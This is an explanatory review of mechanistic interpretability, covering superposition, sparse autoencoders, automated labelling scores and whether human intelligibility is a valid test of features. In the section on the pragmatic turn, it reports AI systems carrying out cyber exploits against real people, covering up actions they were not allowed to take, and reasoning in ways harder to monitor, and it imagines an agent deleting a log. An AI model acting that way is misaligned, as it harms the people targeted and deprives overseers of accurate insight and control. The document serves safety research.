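# Whether human intelligibility is a valid test of features found inside language models

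## What a feature is and what a test of one has to do

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains the outputs of trained neural networks by examining what their internal parts compute. With language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the work usually begins by breaking the model's internal activity into units called features. One feature might correspond to text in Arabic script, another to the word "the" inside a mathematical passage. Researchers can't observe features directly, so they generate candidates by a statistical method and then decide which to accept. They usually accept a candidate if a person, or a second language model standing in for a person, can look at the text on which it is active and say what it responds to. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and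 colleagues (2023) reported that they trusted no metric more than this kind of human judgement. How far this judgement can be trusted depends first on what a feature is supposed to be, and researchers have not settled that.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers transforms in turn. The last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, as is each number in the list. Each layer contains a small feed-forward network, or MLP, whose hidden units are called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

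Some neurons in image models respond to curves and little else, but neurons that stand for a single property of the text seem to be rare in language models. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic.

The alternative is to look for directions. An activation with *n* entries is a point in an *n*-dimensional space, and a property may correspond to a direction that doesn't lie along any one axis. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a point near "queen". If features have directions w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and are present with strengths x₁, x₂,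 x₃ and so on, the activation is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + ... A neuron is the special case in which the direction lies along an axis. Most work on features assumes this account, although it is a hypothesis and some concepts appear to need several dimensions or a curved surface.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of what makes something a feature rather than just any direction. The first is any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat". The second is a property that people understand. They objected that AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, might rely on some chemical regularity that nobody yet understands, and that it would be odd not to call that a feature. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted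 that this definition is slightly circular.

If features are defined as properties that people understand, a test of human understanding can never reject a real feature, because anything nobody understands doesn't count as a feature. Whether intelligibility is a good test is an open question only if the definition doesn't depend on human understanding. Here, a unit is *intelligible* if a person shown its examples can tell where it will and will not be active. The usual word in many papers is "interpretable".

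*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four objects that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, the entries of a learned dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the confusion over the term to an old distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that carries the content, and the content itself, which is the thing in the world that the representation stands for. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean either a direction in the model or the bridge as represented. A label names a content, so testing the label means checking whether a particular vehicle carries that content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) combines vehicle and content in one working definition: a feature for a concept is a structure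 in activation space whose activity predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. This is stricter than requiring only that the concept be readable from the activations, because the structure must also have a causal role. But the definition starts from a concept, so it gives no guidance about a unit for which nobody has a concept.

### Superposition and interference

Elhage and colleagues proposed that feature directions don't line up with the axes because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes few errors as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens. Very few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for instance.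 Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

In the pentagon, each of the five features has a unit vector in the plane, 72 degrees from the next. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the activation is just the first vector. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with that feature's vector, which for unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The reading is 1 for feature 1, cos 72° = 0.309 for its two neighbours, and cos 144° = −0.809 for the other two. The false readings for the absent features are interference. A ReLU with a bias of −0.309 subtracts 0.309 from every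 reading and replaces anything negative with zero. This leaves 0.691 for feature 1 and zero for the four absent features.

| Feature | Reading when only 1 is present | After bias and ReLU | Reading when 1 and 3 are present | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
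| 5 | 0.309 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the general bargain: a negative bias removes small amounts of cross-talk and shrinks every real signal along with them. The last two columns of the table show where it breaks down. When features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their vectors add up to a vector 0.618 long that points exactly along direction 2. The readout misses both features that are there and reports one that is not. A cleverer readout could not do better from this activation alone, because feature 2 at strength 0.618 would have produced the same two numbers. The scheme works only because such coincidences are rare. If each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, a given pair appears together on one token in ten thousand. (The same overlaps also leave traces in the weights that connect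 one unit to another, so-called interference weights.)

Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic, but they can also become polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and text containing four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron although nothing overlaps. A unit that seems to mix features may therefore mix them in the model itself, and there need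 not be a cleaner unit underlying it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the features are directions in superposition, someone has to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Write x for an activation with *n* entries. The version that Bricken and colleagues used has an encoding step and a decoding step:

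f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here E is the encoder matrix, D the decoder matrix, and b and c are learned offsets. The vector f has *m* entries, with *m* usually much larger than *n*, and x̂ is the attempted reconstruction of x. Each entry of f is a latent. The matching column of D is the latent's direction, and the entry itself is its strength on the current token. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise, on average over many activations,

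L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes total activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The columns of D have length 1 because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every fᵢ and doubling every column.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activations. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072, and they studied one of 4,096 most closely. The loss has no term for meaning, or for what the model later does with x. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that finding some specified underlying structure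 is a separate matter. Many papers nonetheless call the latents "features", which assumes what needs to be tested. A latent is only a candidate feature, and some are plainly bad candidates. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and appeared to be by-products of the SAE's training.

### How a unit comes to be judged

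Researchers usually follow much the same procedure for a neuron as for a latent. They run the model over a large body of text and record where the unit is active. They pick out passages, traditionally those with the highest activations, and show them to an annotator, who writes a short description. They then check the description against passages the annotator did not see.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a fully automatic version. They recorded the activity of latents over 10 million tokens, then had a language model describe each latent from forty 32-token passages with the active tokens marked. The descriptions cost about $200 per million latents. Descriptions written from the top examples alone were specific but missed much of what the latent responded to, while sampling evenly across all levels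 of activity sometimes gave descriptions too broad to mean anything. Bricken and colleagues had the same worry about human annotators, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest examples. Their annotator therefore saw examples from the whole range of activity. Without knowing which units were neurons and which were latents, the annotator scored each on a 14-point rubric covering confidence in the interpretation, its specificity, and how well it agreed with the unit's activity and with its effect on the next token.

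At scale, a language model also does the scoring. Three scores are common, and the oldest is simulation. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a neuron in GPT-2 and had it predict the neuron's activity on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

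Detection is a less demanding test. The scorer sees the description and a whole passage, and judges whether the unit is active anywhere in the passage. Some of the passages don't activate the unit, because a description should also indicate where the unit is inactive. A description can score well by getting the kind of text right, even if it gets the exact word wrong.

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with individual tokens marked and decides whether the unit, as described, would be active on those tokens. A description that names the right word but ignores its context can do well on fuzzing and poorly on detection, which is one reason to report both. The term is not always used this way. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a fuzzing task in which the scorer sees passages with tokens masked out and judges whether the missing token would activate the unit, so two fuzzing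 scores may come from different tasks.

All three are automated interpretability scores, and they are easy to overinterpret. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) considers rules that use neither the description nor the text, such as answering "yes" whenever a passage has a different number of marks from the negative examples. Any score that such a rule, or a description shuffled in from another unit, can reach is not evidence for the description under test. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a latent described as "plural nouns" with a detection score of 0.95, in a collection where 100 other latents have the same description. The score shows that the phrase predicts when this latent is active, but detection cannot show whether the phrase fits this latent any better than the other 100.

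### Four claims about one unit

When a latent has a good description and a good score, researchers often conflate four claims that Lamsiyah and colleagues separate in their October 2026 review of 138 SAE studies. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script, and it shows how much the evidence can differ from one claim to another.

The first claim is that the SAE has recovered a true feature of the model. Checking this requires a list of true features, which exists only for artificial data. In one synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, with 128 known features, an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active per input recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents and 23.4% with 50. Recovery can evidently depend heavily on a setting that the experimenter picks. For a real language model, the evidence is only indirect. Bricken and colleagues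 trained a second model from a different random start and found a latent in it whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the Arabic latent. This makes it less likely that the Arabic latent was an accident of a single run, though two models trained on the same text could also share an artefact.

A different claim is that the description predicts where the unit is active and where it is not. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) states the strict version, in which a neuron is active on all and only the inputs that fit its description. Arabic script is easy to test this way because character codes identify it without an annotator. It makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises with activation strength, from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. So "only"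 holds well for strong activations and poorly for weak ones. "All" fails too, because the latent is not active on the common prefix *al-*, the Arabic "the", where a different latent is active instead. The overall correlation between the latent's activation and the character-code test is 0.74.

Neither result bears on the third claim, that the model computes with the feature. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience to distinguish information that is present from information that is used. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent's activity to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and when they fixed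 it at a high value, the model's output changed in the way the label would suggest.

Interventions of this sort are much better evidence than a description, but they can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues construct an example in which the activation is three numbers, (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. The output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. Now take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and copy A's component along it into B. B becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The edit works even though the model does not use this direction to tell A from B. A's component along the direction comes from the first number, which the model ignores, and the edit changes the output through the second number, which was 0 on both inputs. The third number does not change. Interventions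 can also miss parts that the model does use. Hu and colleagues note that after an experimenter removes one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, later components can partly make up for the loss, so the head may look dispensable.

The fourth claim, that a feature is useful for a task, is the one most loosely tied to the others. Someone who wants to find Arabic text can check character codes and needs no SAE. In a benchmark on controlling a model's output language, which Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, a direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5 and the corresponding SAE method scored 42.3, although the two worked at different layers, so the dictionary may not be the cause of the gap. Conversely, a latent can be useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of its mechanism is false. Shi and colleagues use a finer scale with six levels, from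 the presence of information up to an account that predicts the results of new interventions. They also treat a successful readout and a known direction as separate achievements.

### Two ways for a test to go wrong

A test of features can pass a unit that is not a real feature or fail one that is, and a valid test rarely makes either error. "Real" must be defined without reference to human annotators, because if it meant "intelligible to them", an intelligibility test could by definition never fail a real feature. A reasonable minimum is that the model represents the property and uses it in later steps of its computation, whether or not anyone can put it into words.

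A unit can wrongly pass a test of intelligibility for several reasons. An annotator may see only the strongest examples of a polysemantic unit. A vague description may fit hundreds of units. The pattern may also come from the text rather than from anything the model learned, which is why some researchers repeat the procedure on networks with random weights. A test can also wrongly fail a unit. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it; its detection score was 0.6. They also expected that passages of 32 tokens would be too short to reveal latents that depend on long stretches of text. Bricken and colleagues mention units that they understood only after closer inspection. Had they stopped earlier, they would have wrongly judged those units unintelligible.

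How likely a passing latent is to be real also depends on how many of the candidates are real. Suppose a test passes 90% of real features and 30% of everything else. Out of 1,000 latents of which 500 are real, it passes 600, and a quarter of those are wrong. If only 100 are real, it passes 360, and three quarters are wrong. The share of readable latents in a dictionary is not enough to work out either error rate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a statistical approach to running many tests at once, comparing latents with artificial stand-ins that have the same correlations but no true connection to the outcome. This is a sound way to limit false passes, but "real" in that paper means associated with a chosen task, which is closer to the fourth claim than to the third.

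Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition. SAEs of different sizes divide the same activity more or less finely, and in biology, they argue, the right level of description depends on what one wants to explain. If they are right, a real feature cannot be an entry on a unique list. This objection counts against the first claim, but less against a standard based on use, because whether later layers use the information in a given direction does not depend on how many dictionaries describe it. The right thing to test may sometimes be a group of directions. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual latents can change from one SAE training run to the next while the subspace they occupy stays the same.

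False failures are harder to measure than false passes. To estimate false passes, a researcher needs units that are known not to be learned features, and can make them by destroying what the network learned. To estimate false failures, the researcher needs units shown to be real by some evidence other than their readability, such as their measured effect on the model's predictions, and must then count how many of them no annotator can describe. A researcher who discards unreadable units at the start cannot make this second estimate.

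## Three answers to the question

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a person's interpretation of a unit. Some check every other measure against human judgement. Others treat a label as a hypothesis and accept it only if it makes correct predictions and the model uses the unit. Still others think models may compute with real units for which people have no concept, so an annotator's failure to find a pattern is weak evidence against a unit. In practice the views overlap. Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any metric, but they also checked their Arabic latent by changing its activity.

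### Human judgement as the standard

One argument for this view is based on the purpose of interpretability. Anthropic describes its interpretability team's goal as explaining the behaviour of large language models and using the explanations to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. Amodei, the company's chief executive, also worries that opacity makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is sentient. These aims all require someone to understand what the research finds. A unit that nobody can describe may be real but contributes nothing to them, so a method that produces ten thousand such units has failed.

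By the same reasoning, human judgments outrank automated scores. A language model that writes or checks descriptions is a cheaper substitute for a person, and its scores matter because they are supposed to match what a person would conclude. Paulo and Belrose (2025), who had annotators pick out the one passage that did not belong among a latent's examples, call human evaluation "the gold standard". If an automated score disagrees with a careful person's judgment, a researcher who wants units that people understand has an obvious reason to side with the person.

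The purpose of the field explains why researchers want readable units, but it is not evidence that those units are the real ones. Defenders of human judgement therefore also argue that a coherent pattern across many examples is very unlikely to be an accident. Suppose a unit's ten passages were a random sample, and one passage in a thousand mentions a bridge. The chance that all ten mention a bridge is (1/1000)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. The annotator chooses the pattern after looking, so the calculation has to allow for every other pattern that would have seemed just as coherent. Even with a million such patterns, each as common as bridges, the chance that all ten passages share one of them is at most 10⁻²⁴.

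This argument rules out pure chance, but a pattern could still arise in other ways without the model having learned it, because the passages that activate a unit are never a random selection. Passages that share words give the network similar inputs, and even an untrained network tends to respond to similar inputs in similar ways. The argument is therefore weak if it only compares a unit's passages with randomly selected ones.

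Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability startup Goodfire, makes a recent and much bolder case for readable units. Cammarata helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons are tangled. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, because no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

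Cammarata's alternative explanation for most apparent polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An annotator who saw only the finished neuron might well conclude that it responds to two unrelated things. Another neuron responds to the Titanic and also appeared to respond to some unrelated text, but it was often active just before the word "boat". The tool that flagged it had analyzed only the preceding text. If cases like these are typical, inadequate tools led earlier annotators to judge many readable units unintelligible.

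Neurons also avoid a doubt about SAEs. An SAE has its own training objective, so a latent's readability might come from the dictionary rather than the model. Neurons can be studied without training a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an active neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the running total that each layer passes to the next. A neuron is therefore part of the model's computation by construction, though its label may still be wrong. Shone and Dunlap go beyond reading examples by choosing neurons for what they add to the model's output as well as for what activates them.

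Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and concedes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. Two closely related idioms in different languages, for example, could be one job or two. The same "iy" neuron would pass with a judge who had watched it grow but might fail with one who had not, so human judgement can be the final test only if there is some agreement about what the judge should know first.

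### A label as a hypothesis

In 2024 Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that work on SAEs had come to rely on an assumption that few people would defend if it were stated explicitly. Smith called it the strong feature hypothesis and separated it into claims that can be true or false independently.

The modest claim is that networks represent some things as directions in activation space. Smith considers this well supported. A much stronger claim is that everything the model computes consists of manipulating these directions. A further claim, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, is that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand by looking at it in isolation. Someone who accepts all three claims can expect a large enough catalogue of features to describe the model completely. Safety might then be a matter of searching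 the catalogue for anything dangerous. But a model could compute entirely with directions and still have many that mean nothing to people. Finding thousands of readable directions supports only the modest claim. Ranking dictionaries by how many of their latents people can read takes the monosemanticity assumption for granted.

Smith's clearest counterexample is a loop counter, a number that a computer program increases by one each time it repeats a step. The counter has an exact role in the program but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, an annotator reading the passages on which it was active would probably see no pattern, and no one could understand it without first understanding the procedure that used it. Smith doesn't claim to have found one in a language model, but argues that nothing rules it out and that a test based on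 reading examples would reject it.

A label can also be wrong when it seems to fit. Smith searched small language models for latents involved in handling relative clauses, and found several that appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But across the whole dataset, the examples that most strongly activated many of these latents suggested something narrower. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, Smith proposes that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. If so, a label written from examples is a guess about use, which may be right in one circuit and wrong in another.

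Simple arithmetic on another of Smith's examples, about coloured shapes, shows that readable labels can leave open which features a model uses. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions, and a red circle gives an activation of strength 1 along "red" and strength 1 along "circle". An SAE could learn those six directions, or it could learn nine combined ones, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Each combined direction is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, divided by √2 to give it length 1.

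| Dictionary | Latents active on a red circle | Strengths | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate latents | "red", "circle" | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| Nine combined latents | "red circle" | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the combined one has a smaller penalty, so training favours the wrong latents in an SAE with room for nine. An annotator could give all nine excellent labels and still not be able to tell from the examples that the model treats colour and shape separately. An experimenter might discover this by removing the red component and checking whether the model's handling of red squares and red triangles changes along with its handling of red circles.

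A correct label may still explain less than it seems to. Smith points out that saying a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature does not explain how it recognises Arabic. The feature might look up Arabic characters, or it might respond to grammar. The label "Arabic feature" would fit both, but they would behave differently on, say, Arabic written in Latin letters.

Smith's most general objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the idea that whatever a mind knows must be written down somewhere inside it. A chess player who consults an inner picture of the board still has to choose a move from that picture, which is the original problem again. At some point there has to be machinery that simply behaves in the right way, and Dennett calls this sort of knowledge tacit. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero can rank one move above another because a search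 through a very large number of continuations gave that move a better result. The ranking is then stored somewhere, but the reason for it need not be stored in anything smaller than the whole search. If a language model pursued a goal in this tacit way, a complete catalogue of its features could have no entry for the goal.

It is hard to say how much weight this deserves. Smith offers a literal tree search as proof that tacit computation is possible, but would be surprised to find one in a language model's weights, and the example does not show that tacit computation is common. Smith has since said that the original argument was too cautious, that the strong hypothesis has lost much of its support, and that SAEs remain useful for exploring a model as long as nobody mistakes their latents for the model's ground-truth variables.

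Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, reaches a related conclusion from the philosophy of language. Holism about meaning is the view that a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. Grindrod thinks language models fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together in a space. The axes of that space don't matter. Researchers treat two spaces of different sizes as capturing the same meaning for "king" if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. SAEs appear to threaten this picture. If every activation is a sum of latents, perhaps the meaning of "king" is a sum of parts such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and doesn't depend on the word's neighbours.

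Grindrod argues that an SAE's success at rebuilding activations is no evidence that its latents are units of meaning. The opposing argument is that because an SAE rebuilds an activation by adding up latents, the latents must be the parts of the activation, and hence the parts of its meaning. Grindrod responds with an analogy in which every English word is printed on its own sheet of A4 paper and each sheet is cut into ten equal columns. Many of the strips will be duplicates, and one strip can help rebuild many different words. The words that share a strip have something in common, but it comes from the font and the cutting, not from what the words mean. Grindrod allows that the readability of the latents is some evidence that they are units of meaning, and so goes on to examine what the latents are.

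One example is the word "growing" in the first paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator speaks of growing grim about the mouth. Only four of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied are noticeably active on it. Their human labels refer to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me", "myself" or "I", and physical verbs or verbs to do with the body. A language model had labelled the last of these latents as responding to words for physical actions and states involving force or effort. Growing grim involves neither, so if that label is right, the latent should be inactive. Grindrod looked at the latent's strongest examples, which include "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and suggests that it responds to verbs that take a body part as one of their arguments. A label treated as a hypothesis should be replaced by a more exact one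 when its prediction fails, as happened here, and the new label also needs testing on fresh passages.

The four latents also make poor building blocks for the meaning of "growing", since the first contributes nearly all of it. Larger dictionaries don't help, because an SAE with tens of millions of latents has more latents than there are words, so nothing in training pushes it to find anything basic. Sparsity can even produce odd exceptions. If one latent responds to the name "Lily", activations are sparser when the latent for women's names doesn't also respond to it, so the SAE may learn "women's names other than Lily". An annotator would probably label that latent "women's names" and miss the exception.

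Grindrod ends by treating latents as items in the same network of similarities as words, not as something more basic. This requires latents to be countable, but directions are not, since there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod replies that we should not expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between the one for salt and the one for air conditioning. That reply relies on intuition about human meanings. A model might use the halfway direction for something, and we could find out only by experiment. The paper is about word meaning and proposes no test for latents, but if Grindrod is right about holism, a label that describes one latent on its own leaves out the relations that give the latent its content.

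Two of the largest interpretability teams have turned away from complete decomposition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six other members of the Google DeepMind team, reported in December 2025 that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by empirical feedback. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published by Anthropic's team on 3 December 2026, says the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the previous year, the team had put more of its effort into work that should affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

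Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Safety researchers need interpretability now to understand misbehaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will shape a model. So far they have relied heavily on reading what models write, including their written reasoning. This may become less informative as models do more thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its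 context led to the decision.

The pragmatic turn raises the standard of evidence for a feature's label, because it changes what the label has to be good for. It doesn't show that features are unreal. An investigator who finds that a latent labelled "concealment" was active just before an agent deleted a log needs to know whether the label is accurate in that context and whether the latent influenced the deletion. A plausible reading of the latent's top examples doesn't establish either. Labels are still needed, though. Lindsey lists clear public communication about the causes of misalignment among the team's tasks, and that requires explanations people can understand.

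### Real units that match no human concept

Anyone who asks for confirmed labels still assumes that a correct label exists. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They write H for the set of human concepts and M for the set of machine concepts. Some concepts lie in only one set, and the three expect careful inspection to reveal differences even where the sets seem to overlap. For example, a model's concept of sentiment, or of good code, would be similar to ours but not identical.

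Hewitt and colleagues' best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move reflected a general concept, a pattern in the position that people had not thought of and still have not understood. The move is good evidence that AlphaGo evaluated the position differently from human players. It is weaker evidence for a concept, because AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations, and Smith's argument about tacit knowledge implies that the reason for the move may not have been stored as a pattern. Better evidence for such concepts comes from later work in which researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four chess grandmasters.

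If machine concepts differ from ours, familiar labels will mislead. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit that correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of a text, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues think this was not a bad label, but that it encourages researchers to see what they hoped to see. They would call it sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has yet worked out. More generally, they propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. As a first demonstration, they trained a few such words into a language model.

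Hewitt and colleagues argue that words have the right level of detail for explaining models. English has no word for the exact position of the chairs around one particular table, because people would rarely need it, while a word like "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. Words that stay in use are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, and they combine with other words. Hewitt and colleagues think explanations of models should also be at an intermediate level, between individual circuits and overall behaviour.

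An obvious objection is that existing words are enough, since they can always be combined into a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, agreeing that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at length, but they reply that a long description is no substitute for a word. Someone who had to describe a house every time could hardly go on to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This is a fair point about communication, but it narrows the disagreement with those who rely on human judgement. If every machine concept has a description of some length, a unit fails an intelligibility test because the test allows only a short phrase or because the annotator gave up. A later summary of the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, makes the stronger claim that human languages as they now exist "are not up to the challenge".

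Others expect the problem to go away as models improve, since the overlap between human and machine concepts has grown quickly as models learned to write poetry and code. Hewitt and colleagues answer that this held while machines were catching up with people, but that machines which surpass people will have concepts people lack. Neither side offers a measurement, and the trend could go either way. Still others hope for an exhaustive map of features and circuits. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm. They also ask why, if researchers had already found high-level concepts of safety inside models, the teams that train models to be safe weren't using them. This is weak evidence that researchers hadn't found such concepts, because a concept can be real and still be a poor thing to train on.

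Hewitt and colleagues still want people to learn machine concepts, and they say that a new word succeeds only if its meaning is within reach of what the learner already knows. But they claim that a unit can be real before anyone understands it, much as Elhage and colleagues said of whatever chemical regularity AlphaFold might have found. On this view, an annotator's failure to understand a unit reflects the limits of the annotator's vocabulary, and the right response is to study the unit further.

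The best-known experimental support for this view is older than SAEs and comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier gives a different answer. Most researchers regarded these as malfunctions in 2019, when Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the classifier was responding to patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the class.

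They used "feature" for any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an opponent has made the worst possible small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

The shape of a dog's head is presumably a robust feature. A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but fragile. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a classifier from using such features.

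To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which no other features were useful. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and altered each one until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class. The largest permitted alteration, if spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers that make up an image, would change each number by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. They then gave each image the label of its new class, so the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They also repeated the procedure with larger photographs from nine broad classes of ImageNet.

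| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy in the last row is lower but more convincing. When every dog has the label of the next class in the list, the visible shape of a dog predicts that label perfectly. A classifier that learned the visible shapes would mislabel every ordinary dog and score close to zero. An accuracy of 43.7% has to come from patterns in the alterations, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs, or they would not have helped the classifier label them.

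Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* that some alterations carry no such information. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one classifier but not others trained on the same data. A new classifier trained on these images with their new labels learned nothing that helped with ordinary photographs, so the weakness lay in the original classifier and not in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist, but pointed out that their own claim requires only some adversarial examples to contain predictive patterns. Together, the two results imply that a pattern people can't see may be either information or a malfunction, and that training a new network on it is one way to find out which.

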